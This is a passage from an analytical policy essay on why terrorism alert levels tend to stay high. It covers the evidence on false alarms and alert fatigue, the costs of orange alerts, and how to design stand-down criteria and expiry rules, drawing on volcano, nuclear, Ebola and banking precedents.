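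Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, telephoned 804 people in 17 counties soon after severe weather. The odds that someone had taken protective action fell by about 18% for every 10-percentage-point increase in a county's false-alarm ratio.

People's impression of how often false alarms happened made no significant difference. About 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although the official false alarm ratio was above 50% in most areas. People seem unlikely to have lost faith because of false alarms they hadn't noticed. With only 17 counties, some other difference between them could easily have produced the result.

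Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect in four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Neither the actual false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings in a county predicted whether people reported taking action. The published p-values imply that a 10-point rise in the ratio could have lowered the odds of acting by about 6% at most, a third of what Trainor and colleagues estimated. After a false alarm, respondents mostly felt relief and gratitude, and no more anger than during the warning. About 44% said false alarms made them more critical of later warnings, but 58% said they became more likely to listen and follow directions.

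These surveys rely on what people say they did, and people who ignored a warning may not admit it. The casualty figures don't have that weakness, so they are the strongest evidence that false alarms do some harm. The harm is probably smaller than the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests.

Little of the tornado research applies to a threat level that stays high for years. Everyone can see when a tornado warning was wrong because it covers a stated area for a stated time, but errors are harder to see in a "severe" level with no expiry date. The research is more relevant to short rises that aren't followed by an attack, such as a few days at critical or a few weeks at orange.

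### Habituation to a constant signal

Hospitals and clinics have the best data on people who see the same alerts over and over. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York City. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year about recommended care and accepted about one in five.

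The acceptance rate might be low because clinicians have too many alerts to sort through, or because they get used to each alert over time. The researchers compared these explanations, and the evidence favoured the first. Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% with each 5-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The study was observational, so clinicians who received many reminders may have differed in other ways, although the analysis adjusted for how ill their patients were.

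Ancker and colleagues tested the second explanation by following six newly introduced reminders. Only one, for flu vaccination, had an early peak in acceptance followed by a drop, probably because some patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere. But six reminders is a small sample, and an earlier study that they cite, by Embi and Leonard (2012), found that doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

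The finding about overload doesn't apply to a national threat level, which is a single signal and doesn't interrupt anyone. It may apply to a security manager who also receives dozens of bulletins. The research on getting used to one alert is more relevant, but its results are mixed and it covers only months. The argument that people stop noticing a level after five years is based on common sense and the arithmetic above.

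Complaints are an unreliable sign of the harm done by a permanently high alert level. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of research on patient monitoring, found that 30 of 48 studies of alerts reported mainly negative effects, and that staff in some hospitals had deliberately turned alarms off. But some clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said that useless alerts caused them less fatigue because they had stopped relying on them. If nobody complains about a threat level that hasn't changed for years, people may be content with it or may have forgotten about it.

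### Running out of room at the top

American officials cited the end of the Hajj when they lowered the alert from orange to yellow in February 2003. Shapiro and Cohen report that an unnamed administration official gave the press another reason. War with Iraq was close, and the administration wanted to be able to raise the level when the war began without going to red. A red alert would have meant closing public facilities and might have caused panic. The level was back at orange 18 days later.

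If that account is right, officials lowered the level because they needed the space rather than because the danger had fallen. Shapiro and Cohen call it the first publicised case of officials adjusting the level for reasons unrelated to the threat, and they think it damaged the system's credibility.

Australia and Spain have also run short of room, because both keep the next level up for a specific or imminent attack.

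These are individual cases, so they give no effect size. But this harm applies to a permanently high level more directly than the others do, because it doesn't depend on anyone's psychology. When Britain is at severe, the only higher level is critical, which brings security measures that nobody can keep up for long. If the danger doubled for a year but no attack was imminent, JTAC could not show the change on the scale.

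### Why Americans stopped trusting the colours

Shapiro and Cohen blame the failure of the American colour codes on a lack of trust. The federal government could not order states, cities or companies to protect themselves, so it had to persuade them that protection was worth the expense. It could do that by sharing intelligence, which might expose sources, or by earning enough trust that people would act on a colour alone. The system's designers assumed people would trust the government and included no way to regain lost trust.

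Several events could have weakened public trust in the alerts. In September 2003 the Department of Homeland Security decided that it would raise the alert level only on credible, detailed evidence of an imminent attack. In July 2005 it raised the level for public transport while saying it had no specific, credible information about an imminent attack. A month later it lowered the level because there were no specific threats. Tom Ridge, the first homeland security secretary, said after leaving office that others had sometimes pushed hard to raise the level on grounds he found weak. By August 2004 about 40% of Americans thought politics was at least part of the reason for the increases.

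The polls that Shapiro and Cohen collected are the most direct evidence of how the public responded to a terrorism alert level. In March 2003, 73% of respondents could name the current colour, but only 57% thought the system provided useful information, and 9% had changed their daily routine because of an alert. Officials often told people to carry on as normal, so the last figure is weaker evidence against the system than it seems. Critics at the time asked why nobody needed to do anything if the threat was serious.

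Local authorities' reactions are better evidence, since the alerts were meant to make them act. At the first orange alert, in September 2002, police in Phoenix, Arizona, put officers on twelve-hour shifts, but they did nothing comparable at later alerts. Utah raised its state level for the first alert but left it at yellow for the later ones, citing a lack of specific information.

Distrust isn't the only possible explanation. Many places got no federal money towards the cost of an alert, and a police chief in a quiet town might have trusted Washington and still seen no reason to pay for overtime. Phoenix may also have learned that its first response was excessive. Local authorities lost interest after a few short alerts in less than a year, so their behaviour is evidence about repeated alarms, not a constant one.

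Shapiro and Cohen propose agreeing on the measures in advance. An alert colour alone would trigger only cheap, sensible steps, such as updating contact lists. For anything more, the government would order specific measures in specific places, such as escorts for hazardous shipments or twice as many guards at named plants, from a list already negotiated with states, cities and industry. Each set of measures would have its own standard of intelligence, with stronger intelligence required for measures that caused more economic disruption. A company asked to double its guards could then infer how serious the threat was without seeing any secret intelligence.

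Shapiro and Cohen draw on psychological research showing that people are more willing to obey an authority they can't check if they think its procedures are fair. Nobody had tried their scheme with terrorism alerts, and a similar plan had already failed. The original designers gave agencies and local officials twelve months to say what they would do at each colour of alert. Most never did, because they would have borne the cost of the work and received nothing for it. Shapiro and Cohen would therefore start with the 46 most threatened urban areas and make federal grants conditional on taking part.

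The scheme would also help officials scale back precautions, although its proposers don't discuss this. If each measure has its own standard of evidence, officials can withdraw the expensive ones when the evidence weakens, without changing the alert colour.

### What orange cost

In June 2004 the General Accounting Office reported that the extra costs of orange alerts to federal agencies were generally below 1% of their homeland security funding for fiscal year 2003. It warned that the figures were imprecise and perhaps incomplete. The whole country was at orange for 60 days that year. If the reported costs cover roughly that much time, a full year at orange would have cost agencies up to about 6% of that funding.

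The costs weighed more heavily on cities. *American Voice 2004* (2004), from the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, an advocacy group, reports that Los Angeles put its costs at up to $2 million for each week at orange. The police chief of Portland, Maine, estimated $5,000 a week in overtime. Putnam County, New York, with 84,000 residents, spent $99,038 on the three-week alert of February 2003. At the same rates, a year at orange would have cost Los Angeles up to $104 million and Putnam County about $1.7 million, or about $20 per resident.

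A permanent alert would probably cost less than that, because a city would hire officers instead of paying overtime, or would stop responding, as Phoenix did.

Under the cost-loss rule, spending $2 million a week to prevent a hypothetical $1 billion attack on Los Angeles is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of an attack by at least 0.2 percentage points a week. That amounts to preventing about one attack every ten years. A reduction that large is easy to believe for a few weeks when there is intelligence about a plot, but much harder to believe as a long-run average for one city.

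In Britain, the most visible drawback of the critical level is that it takes soldiers away from their other duties to serve as guards.

### What the extra policing achieved

Alerts also put more police on the streets, which can have benefits unrelated to terrorism. In *Using Terror Alert Levels to Estimate the Effect of Police on Crime*, Klick and Tabarrok (2005) used the American alerts to measure one such benefit, a reduction in crime. Cities with a lot of crime tend to hire more police, so a simple comparison of cities can make it look as though police cause crime. Terrorism alerts avoid this problem because ordinary crime doesn't affect when they happen.

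In "Using Terror Alert Levels to Estimate the Effect of Police on Crime", Jonathan Klick and Alexander Tabarrok examined 506 days of crime reports from Washington, D.C., between March 2002 and July 2003, which included four orange alerts. The city averaged 110 crimes a day. On orange days there were about 7 fewer, a drop of 6.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 13 fewer. Crime fell by about 15% in the police district around the National Mall, which contains the most likely terrorist targets. It did not rise in the other districts, so criminals don't seem to have simply moved there.

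Fewer tourists might have meant fewer victims, but midday underground ridership fell by less than 3% on orange days, and controlling for ridership barely changed the result. Klick and Tabarrok's list of alert dates omits about 13 of the 74 official orange days. If they used the same dates in their analysis, they counted some orange days as normal ones, and their estimate is probably slightly smaller than the true effect.

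Seven fewer crimes a day is about 51 a week. If the alerts cost Washington as much as Los Angeles reported, each prevented crime cost around $39,000. Nearly two-thirds of the crimes in the data were thefts, including thefts of and from cars, so lower crime alone is unlikely to justify the expense. But lower crime does reduce the net cost of an alert that officials want for other reasons.

This benefit comes from the police, not the alert colour. Klick and Tabarrok heard unofficially that the department switched from three eight-hour shifts a day to two twelve-hour ones, which would put 50% more officers on the street at any time. Officers can work those shifts for a few weeks but not for years. A city that wants to reduce crime permanently can hire more police without declaring an alert.

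Protection against terrorism is the main benefit, and it is much harder to measure. Shapiro and Cohen give the example of the group behind the 2002 Bali bombings, which first planned to attack the American embassy in Jakarta, found it well guarded and chose easier targets in Bali, where it killed 202 people. Diverting an attack is useful if it delays the attackers or leads them to a less damaging target, but counting only attacks on guarded sites would overstate the benefit.

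### Do costly levels come down faster?

If the burden of a high alert level puts pressure on officials to lower it, high levels should end sooner when that burden is obvious. The British and American records allow a rough test of this, with Spain as a check.

| Level | What it added | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| UK critical | Exceptional security, including soldiers on guard duty in 2017 | 2 to 4 days |
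| US orange, whole country | Police overtime and longer shifts | 10 to 30 days |
| US orange, public transport | Extra security in one sector | 36 days |
| US orange, financial firms | Extra security at firms in three areas | 101 days |
| UK severe or above | Usually no change in the general response level | 86 to 1,893 days |
| US orange, flights | Little beyond rules that officials ordered separately | More than 4½ years |
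| Spain, level 4 | Police measures, tightened repeatedly | 11 years so far |

Most of the table fits. The comparison within Britain is the most persuasive part, because the same analysts set every level. The critical level is expensive and has never lasted a week. On average, the severe level has lasted about as long as the substantial level, and it requires no additional general security measures.

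An objection is that critical would come down within days even if it cost nothing, because it is for attacks expected very soon. The American record helps to separate the effect of cost from that of imminence. The first four nationwide orange alerts all ended within 30 days, although they came before the department adopted its rule about imminent attacks. Officials never lowered the orange alert for flights, although it followed the discovery of a specific plot that the British police had already broken up. Shapiro and Cohen doubted that the colour had any effect on flights apart from the rules on hand luggage, and an alert that required nothing extra of anyone could stay in place without objection.

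But officials had tied most of the nationwide alerts to dates such as the Hajj or a public holiday, so the alerts would have ended quickly whatever they cost. Spain is also a clear exception, since level 4 there involves real police work. The cost there may be hard to see because it is part of ordinary police budgets, which would mean that the visibility of a cost matters more than its size, but that is a guess. Overall, the evidence supports the idea but does not prove it.

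If the idea is right, alert fatigue can make a ratchet worse. When local police stop responding to an alert, it no longer burdens them, and they lose their reason to ask for it to end. Officials then have even less reason to lower the level.

Cost can also lead officials to lower a level too soon, because a police force can run out of overtime money before the danger has passed. Cost pressure is useful for prompting officials to review a level, but it isn't evidence that lowering the level is safe.

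## Writing the criteria for standing down

A stand-down criterion sets out in advance the terms for ending an alert, so that when the alert gets expensive, the decision doesn't depend on who most wants to stop paying for it. The criterion has to specify which indicators count, how low they must go and for how long, who confirms the readings, how far the level drops, which measures end first and what would bring them back.

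Terrorism agencies publish almost nothing of this kind. Volcanologists, nuclear engineers, epidemiologists and the designers of factory alarms do.

### Indicators that can mislead

Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines had been quiet for about 500 years when it began showing signs of unrest in the spring of 1991. On 13 May, the Philippine volcano institute, PHIVOLCS, and the US Geological Survey introduced a five-level alert scheme based on earthquakes, ground movement, steam and gas. *Eruption Hazard Assessments and Warnings*, by Punongbayan, Newhall and colleagues, describes how they ran it.

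Falling readings sometimes pointed to greater danger. Sulphur dioxide emissions rose tenfold in the second half of May, which the team took as a sign of rising magma. When emissions suddenly dropped in early June, the team counted the drop among its reasons for raising the level from 2 to 3. A decline in earthquakes can also be misleading, because they may die down when magma is so near the surface that it has no more rock to break, or when it has lost gas, thickened and paused. A rule that lowered the level whenever earthquakes became rarer could have lowered it just before the eruption.

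Relying on one indicator nearly caused trouble too. On 19 May a colleague overseas, who had analysed only earthquake recordings, advised that the swarm was "not very dangerous". The team set this advice aside because they also had the gas measurements. The volcano's largest eruption came on 15 June.

A stand-down criterion should therefore use several kinds of evidence and state what a fall in each could mean. This is easier where a fall has only one plausible explanation, as it often does in a nuclear power station. The standard American guidance is NEI 99-01, from the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body. Its sixth revision (NEI 2012) allows a plant to lower its emergency class when the condition that triggered it no longer exists and the plant has met any requirements of its own.

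That wording is less helpful when the trigger is an event. If a reactor fails to shut down automatically and an operator shuts it down by hand, the plant must still declare an emergency, even if the problem is over by then. The absence of the triggering condition therefore can't show when to stand down. A terrorist attack is also this sort of trigger. For such events, the criterion has to be based on some other condition that can end, such as the attackers being at large.

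### How far below the trigger

Engineers use the term "deadband" for the gap between the point that sets off an alarm and the point that clears it. This is the hysteresis described earlier, and they have unusually concrete rules for choosing its width.

*AutoQuiz*, a practice question from the International Society of Automation (ISA), concerns how far pressure should fall below the alarm point before the alarm clears. The gauge runs from 0 to 100, normal pressure is 50, the alarm sounds at 60, and the signal wobbles by a little under 2. The right gap is 2, so the alarm clears at 58. With a gap of 1, the wobble would set off the alarm repeatedly. A gap of 5 is more than twice the wobble and uses up half the distance between normal and alarm. With a gap of 10, the alarm would stay on until the pressure fell below normal.

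The width of the deadband, the gap between the thresholds for raising and clearing an alarm, should depend on the noise in the signal, not on nervousness about clearing the alarm. City of Tulsa's *Alarm Standard*, written for the city's water system, warns that too wide a deadband produces "stale" alarms, which stay on when conditions are normal. Calculating the deadband from the sensor's full range can make it too wide. If a pump works between 0 and 100 psi but its sensor reads up to 500, a 2% deadband is 10 psi instead of 2. An alert agency would make the same mistake if it based the gap on the worst year on record instead of on ordinary fluctuations.

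Counts of rare events are very noisy. Disrupted plots in Britain averaged 9.0 a year before November 2019 and 3.3 a year from 2020. If plots come to light independently, a rule that lowered the level after any quarter with no more than one disrupted plot would be met in 34% of quarters even at the higher rate. A rule that required no more than three in a year would be met in only 2% of years at the higher rate and in 58% at the lower one. The annual rule is much safer, but it would often make officials wait more than a year after the danger had fallen.

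### How long the quiet must last

Alarm designers also use delays. An on-delay holds back an alarm until the bad reading has lasted for a set time. An off-delay lets the alarm sound at once but keeps it on for a set time after the reading returns to normal. Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) suggests starting with delays of 15 seconds for pressure and flow and 60 seconds for temperature and liquid level.

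The Pinatubo scheme used off-delays measured in days, to guard against a lull before an eruption. PHIVOLCS revised them in December 1992.

| Step down | Wait under the May 1991 scheme | Wait under the December 1992 scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 4 | None given | 12 hours |
| 4 to 3 | 1 week | 2 weeks |
| 4 to 2 | Not mentioned | 2 weeks |
| 3 to 2 | 72 hours | 2 weeks |

Each waiting period starts when activity drops, so renewed activity restarts it. Punongbayan and colleagues don't explain how they chose the lengths of these periods. The 12-hour wait before going from level 5 to level 4 makes sense, because level 4 already called for people near the volcano to leave, so the change removes little protection.

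The eruption never tested the original waits, because the level kept rising, to 3 on 5 June, 4 on 7 June and 5 on 9 June, before the large explosions began on 12 June. Afterwards PHIVOLCS kept the level up for much longer than the minimum. Its three periods at level 3 that ended in a drop to level 2 lasted 91, 74 and 115 days. Activity may have stayed high for most of that time, but the written rule wouldn't have required PHIVOLCS to lower the level if activity had fallen. The rule only forbids lowering the level too early, although Punongbayan and colleagues call the procedure automatic and say it was meant to ensure that the level came down.

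A stand-down rule should also specify whether its waiting periods overlap, which the 1991 rule does not. If activity fell from level 4 to level 2 in a single day, officials might have to wait one week or ten days, depending on whether the 72 hours began immediately or only after the first step down.

### Declaring an Ebola outbreak over

Epidemiologists have done the most to work out how long a quiet period should be. Its length has practical consequences because the resources for fighting an outbreak typically stay in place until somebody declares it over (Linton, Lovell-Read and colleagues, 2022, *When Do Epidemics End?*).

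The World Health Organization recommends declaring an Ebola outbreak over once 42 days have passed without a new case since the last possible exposure to a recorded patient. This is twice the longest expected incubation period of 21 days. In practice the count starts when the last patient recovers or receives a safe burial. During the outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo that began in 2018, doctors discharged the only remaining patient on 3 March 2020 after two negative tests, according to *Public health round-up*.

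Because the clock starts at recovery, a slow recovery delays the declaration. Hart, Buckingham and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing the timing of an end-of-outbreak declaration*, studied two other outbreaks in the same country, one of 8 cases in Likati in 2017 and one of 130 cases in Équateur province in 2020. Officials followed the 42-day rule in both, but the declaration came 52 days after the last patient fell ill in Likati and 67 days after in Équateur.

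An alternative is to estimate the chance of further cases and stop when it is low enough. The most widely used method comes from the epidemiologist Hiroshi Nishiura and colleagues. It needs the dates on which patients fell ill and two facts about the disease. One is $p_y$, the chance that a patient infects $y$ other people. The other is $F(s)$, the chance that someone they infect falls ill within $s$ days of them. If a patient who fell ill on day $t_i$ infected $y$ people, the chance that all of them have fallen ill by day $t$ is $F(t-t_i)^y$. Averaging over $y$ and multiplying across patients gives

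$$P(\text{no further cases}) = \prod_i \sum_y p_y\, F(t-t_i)^y$$

Suppose each patient infects one other person on average, but most infect nobody and a few infect many (a negative binomial distribution with dispersion 0.2). Suppose also that the gap between one person falling ill and the next averages 15 days, and that the share of gaps longer than $s$ days is

$$S = e^{-s/5}\left(1 + \frac{s}{5} + \frac{s^2}{50}\right)$$

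For a single last patient, the chance of further cases is then $1 - (1 + 5S)^{-0.2}$. By 42 days after the patient fell ill, $S$ is about 1%, and so is the chance of another case. An official who will tolerate a 1% risk should therefore wait that long.

Nishiura's formula is an approximation that leaves out whether the last patient has already infected anyone. A patient who has infected nobody after six weeks is probably one of the many who never infect anybody. If contact tracers know that the last patient has infected nobody so far, the risk under the same assumptions is only $1 - (1 - S/1.2)^{0.2}$, and the wait is shorter.

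| Tolerated risk of another case | Wait by Nishiura's method | Wait if the last patient is known to have infected nobody so far |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 31 days | 19 days |
| 1% | 42 days | 31 days |
| 0.1% | 57 days | 46 days |
| 0.01% | 70 days | 60 days |

All these waits start on the day the last patient fell ill. Each tenfold cut in the tolerated risk, from 1% downwards, adds about two weeks. The wait is also longer when several people have fallen ill recently. If four people had fallen ill on the last day instead of one, the wait to reach the 1% threshold would be 51 days by Nishiura's method.

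Planners can set the tolerated risk by comparing the cost of another day of response with the damage it is expected to prevent. Suppose a day of emergency response costs 1 and a new case after it ends causes 1,000 in extra damage. By Nishiura's method, waiting from day 44 to day 45 cuts the risk by 0.10 percentage points, which prevents slightly more than 1 in expected damage. Waiting another day prevents only 0.9, so the response should end on day 45, when the remaining risk is about 0.6%.

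Hart and colleagues calculated the probability exactly by averaging over the possible chains of infection, so they didn't need to know who infected whom. Officials used the same 42-day rule to declare both outbreaks over, but the risk of another case on those dates was 0.12% in Likati and 0.01% in Équateur. If officials had accepted a 1% risk, they could have declared the outbreak over 12 days earlier in Likati and 23 days earlier in Équateur.

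Djaafara, Imai and colleagues (2020), in *A Quantitative Framework for Defining the End of an Infectious Disease Outbreak*, reached the opposite conclusion, that 42 days is too short. Their simulations allowed for unreported cases, whereas Hart and colleagues worked from recorded cases. If some cases go unreported, the infection may keep spreading undetected during the quiet period. Thompson, Morgan and Jalava modelled this problem in a 2019 paper on surveillance. They found that health workers had to detect 79% of cases for 42 quiet days to give 95% confidence that an Ebola outbreak was over. If health workers detected only 40%, they had to wait 62 days for the same confidence.

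So the two conclusions are compatible. Likati had intensive contact tracing, and *Exact calculation of end-of-outbreak probabilities using contact tracing data* suggests that this is why a shorter wait might have been enough there. The length of the quiet period should depend on how well officials can detect new cases, and a criterion that gives a number of days without a minimum standard of surveillance is incomplete.

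Djaafara and colleagues proposed declaring an Ebola outbreak over 63 days after the last known patient fell ill, then continuing enhanced surveillance for 90 days. Under that rule, the Likati outbreak would have been declared over 11 days later than it was, and the Équateur outbreak 4 days earlier.

The models can give a high probability that an outbreak is over when more cases are still to come, so officials should be wary of very small risk estimates. *Exact calculation of end-of-outbreak probabilities using contact tracing data* applied its method to the Likati outbreak and to a Nipah virus outbreak in Bangladesh, each as it would have looked just before the second case. It gave a 96% chance that the Likati outbreak was already over and a 98% chance for the Nipah outbreak. The assumptions about how the diseases spread may have been wrong. But the results are surprising partly because of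 the choice of examples, since a single case that infects nobody is rarely studied as an outbreak.

### Who confirms it

At Pinatubo only the director of PHIVOLCS could set the alert level, although scientists were watching from both sides of the mountain. Punongbayan and colleagues recommend giving this authority to one person or group, because observers in different places can't all keep up with a changing volcano.

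Two of the rises in June 1991 rested partly on false reports, one of a new lava spine and the other of a pyroclastic flow, an avalanche of hot ash and gas. The second report helped raise the level to 5 and persuade people to leave before the large eruptions began. A false report that the danger had eased might have sent them home. This is a good reason to raise a level on an unconfirmed report but lower it only on a confirmed one, provided somebody tries to confirm it.

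Nuclear plants are supposed to verify readings before raising or lowering an alert level, but only raising it has a deadline. American regulations require plants to be able to declare an emergency within 15 minutes of the evidence becoming available. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) sets no time limit for ending one. At least one American plant also tells its emergency director to consult state authorities and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission before lowering or ending a general emergency, the most serious class. Consultation makes a hasty decision less likely, but each extra party can also cause delay.

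Tulsa's standard describes "latching" industrial alarms, which stay on after conditions return to normal until an operator resets them. An operator can forget to do so. The OPC Foundation's *B.1.5 Example for On-Delay, Off Delay and ReAlarmTime*, part of a standard for industrial software, describes a remedy for alarms that stay active too long. After a set time, the alarm becomes unacknowledged again, as if it had just gone off, and the operator has to look at it again.

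### How many steps, and which measures first

The 1992 Pinatubo scheme lets the level fall straight from 4 to 2. PHIVOLCS had already skipped a level in September 1991, when it went from 5 to 3. NEI's sixth revision also recommended skipping levels after the worst nuclear emergencies. After a general emergency, or a site area emergency with long-term damage, a plant would end the emergency outright and enter a recovery phase. It could step down gradually from an alert, the second-lowest of the four classes.

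Lowering an alert level in small steps is useful when each step produces evidence about whether the next is safe, but less useful when the lower classes describe a different problem. A damaged reactor that has become stable doesn't resemble a plant with a minor fault, so moving it down through the classes would give people little information.

NEI (2024) deleted the recommendation, a half-page table, from the seventh revision after feedback that it was "not useful", but kept a section on lowering and ending emergencies. The feedback may be fair, since most rows only referred plants to their own procedures.

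Officials can ease a protective measure before they lower the alert level, or keep it in place afterward, depending on the danger it addresses. PHIVOLCS recommended evacuating everyone within 40 km of Pinatubo at the height of the eruption on 15 June 1991, and cut the distance to 20 km three days later while the level stayed at 5. It cut the distance to 10 km when it lowered the level in September. In December it lowered the level again but kept the 10 km zone, because rain and mudflows could still set off explosions in hot deposits on the slopes.

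The 40 km zone was the most disruptive measure and the first to end. Measures that supply evidence should usually end last, since without them nobody can tell whether ending the others was a mistake. The 90 days of extra Ebola surveillance that Djaafara and colleagues proposed would supply such evidence. Some work has to continue for other reasons. In March 2020, *Public health round-up* stressed that the Congolese response should last at least 18 months after the outbreak ended so that survivors could get care.

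### What reverses the decision

A reinstatement trigger can be the ordinary rule for raising the level. PHIVOLCS lowered Pinatubo to level 1 on 5 January 1994, and two weeks later raised it back to level 2 because of renewed earthquakes. This required no special procedure or admission of failure. When the agency raised the level to 3 in June 1991, it also prepared people for a possible reduction by mentioning that it might have to go back to 2.

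Siemens describes a stricter arrangement for alarms that operators temporarily silence, a practice engineers call shelving. A shelved alarm returns automatically after a set time. An agency could likewise relax a measure for, say, 30 days, after which it would return unless somebody confirmed that the relaxation had gone well. This suits measures that are cheap to restart. For expensive ones, it could recreate the ratchet, because the measure would return if nobody acted.

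The faster officials can reinstate an alert, the sooner they should be willing to lower it. In the Ebola example, the response ended on day 45 because a new case afterwards would cause damage of 1,000. If a standby team could limit that damage to 300, the response could end on day 36, with a remaining risk of 2.4%. The savings from a shorter alert can therefore cover the cost of faster reinstatement.

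### When a safeguard should go quickly

Bank regulators have a safeguard that is quicker to lower than to raise. Under the Basel III rules, introduced after the 2008 financial crisis, national authorities can make banks hold extra capital while lending is booming. This countercyclical buffer is normally no more than 2.5% of a bank's assets, weighted by risk. Banks get up to a year's notice of an increase, but a cut takes effect at once. When the pandemic reached Britain in March 2020, the Bank of England immediately cut its rate from 1% to zero, although it had been planning to raise it to 2%.

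The speeds reflect how much harm each error would do. Credit booms build over years, so raising the buffer slowly does little harm, while raising it suddenly could make banks cut their lending. In a crisis, a bank that has to keep its buffer may stop lending just when businesses most need loans. Releasing the buffer a month late could therefore deepen a recession, while releasing it a month early leaves banks with less spare capital for a while.

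At Pinatubo, an extra week in an evacuation camp was miserable and expensive, but returning a week too early could have been fatal. Slow lowering was right there, and fast release of the capital buffer is right for banks, because each avoids the more harmful error. But regulators release the buffer when trouble arrives, so that banks can absorb losses, whereas an evacuation ends when the trouble has passed. The buffer therefore doesn't justify lowering terrorism alerts quickly. It does show that lowering slowly isn't always prudent, and that anyone proposing it has to say which error does more harm.

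### Criteria that fail

Some conditions are almost impossible to meet. If the condition is a year without a disrupted terrorist plot, only about 4% of years would meet it, even at Britain's lower rate of 3.3 plots a year. About 19% of six-month periods would pass without a plot. The ISA alarm with a gap of 10 has the same flaw, because it cannot clear until the pressure falls below normal. Before adopting a criterion, officials should check how often it would have been met in a period that everyone agrees was calm.

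Careless definitions can have the same effect. The original Pinatubo scheme reserved level 5 for an "eruption in progress", which was intended to mean a large explosive one. When a lava dome began growing in the crater in July 1992, PHIVOLCS went to level 5 because the dome was technically an eruption. The dome stopped growing on 30 October, but the level did not return to 2 until 9 December, 148 days after it was raised. Residents could see no eruption, and Punongbayan and colleagues think the long alert probably lost the scientists some of the credibility they had earned in 1991. The revised scheme put dome growth at level 4. It also included a note that explosions in the hot deposits would continue for several years whatever the alert level, so nobody could treat them as a reason to keep the level high.

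An indicator can also fail by measuring the safeguard instead of the danger. Under NEI's sixth revision, once operators have closed off the route by which radioactive material was escaping, the monitor on that route no longer gives a valid reading for classifying the emergency. A low count of weapons inside a building with bag searches at the door is just as uninformative, because the searches can keep the count low even if the threat remains, as in the earlier calculations. Counting the weapons found at the door is better, though it still misses anyone the searches deter.

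Terrorists, unlike volcanoes and viruses, can read stand-down criteria and plan around them. If a government announces that guards will leave after 90 quiet days, a patient group can wait until day 91. The quiet period therefore doesn't show whether the group still intends to attack.

Waiting does put the attackers at risk, however. If investigators have a 2% chance each week of discovering a plot, a group that waits six months has a 41% chance of getting caught. A long quiet period can therefore protect people, as long as investigators keep working through it. But a group that hasn't yet recruited anyone or bought anything gives them little to find, so it can wait at almost no risk.

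Officials can give attackers less reason to wait out the quiet period by keeping its exact length confidential and disclosing it only to whoever reviews their decisions. They can also remove guards from different sites at different times. A better safeguard is to require positive evidence that the threat has weakened, such as arrests that break up a known group, in addition to the passage of time. Officials could then publish the kind of evidence they need without revealing how long the quiet period lasts.

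## Setting expiry dates and compulsory reviews

Even a good stand-down criterion can fail if nobody has to apply it. The rule at Pinatubo stopped officials from lowering the level too early but never required them to lower it. A sunset clause avoids that problem but risks roll-over, where officials renew the measure repeatedly until it is effectively permanent.

### Who has to act

| Arrangement | What happens if nobody acts | Who must act to keep the measure | Example |
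|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic expiry | The measure ends | The official who issued it, by issuing it again | American terrorism alerts since 2011 |
| Review with continuation as the default | The measure continues | Nobody | The British threat level |
| Renewal by vote | The measure ends | A majority of the legislature | A French state of emergency after its first 12 days |

JTAC's analysts must review the British threat level every six months, but the level has no expiry date, so it stays the same if they postpone a review or can't agree. An American alert, by contrast, expires if officials do nothing.

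Automatic expiry is weak when the person who wants the measure can renew it with a signature. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an American state of emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. President Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and his successors renewed it every year for more than four decades.

### The 2009 panel and its 15-day rule

In July 2009 the American homeland security secretary, Janet Napolitano, asked a task force to review the colour-coded alerts. Its members split evenly over whether to keep the colours but agreed that officials had to get better at lowering the alert level. According to the summary published by Security Debrief, they thought a central flaw was that the level "more easily moves up than comes down".

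The task force wanted to cut the five levels to three and make "guarded" the normal one. Most of the country had been at yellow, one step higher, for years. "Guarded" would also have become the lowest level, so the country would have reached the bottom of the scale partly because the scale was shorter.

The more important proposal was a "forcing mechanism" that would return an alert to "guarded" within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it higher. The panel also wanted officials to tell the public afterwards what had happened to the threat.

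The minutes of the meeting that approved the report, the Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009), are vaguer. One council member asked how quickly an alert would return to "guarded". William Webster, who co-chaired the task force, did not specify a period, but replied that the burden would be on those who wanted to keep the alert to make their case clear.

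If alerts under the colour codes had expired after 15 days, officials would have needed intelligence to prolong three of the five nationwide orange alerts. The other two ended within 15 days anyway. If each extension had also lasted 15 days, the 101-day alert for financial firms would have needed six extensions and the orange alert for flights 114. Officials would have struggled to justify most of the flight extensions, since the police had already broken up the original plot.

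However, the panel's summary set no limit on how long an extension could last. A secretary could have overridden the default once and kept the alert in place for years.

### How American bulletins became a standing warning

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) replaced its colour-coded threat levels in April 2011 with the National Terrorism Advisory System. The new system has no everyday level, so there can be times when no alert is in force. Officials can issue an "elevated" or "imminent" alert when they have credible information about a threat. Each alert expires automatically on a set date unless the secretary updates it.

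In 2015 DHS added bulletins, which can describe general trends in terrorism instead of a particular threat. It issued the first that December, after the attacks in Paris and San Bernardino, California. Bulletins also carry end dates, so the history below is a good test of whether an end date prevents a permanent warning.

| Period | Bulletins issued | Breaks in coverage |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 to March 2020 | 11 | One day in May 2018 and four hours in January 2020 |
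| March 2020 to January 2021 | None | About ten months |
| January 2021 to November 2023 | 8 | Two weeks in spring 2021 |
| November 2023 to June 2025 | None | About 19 months |
| June to September 2025 | 1 | None |

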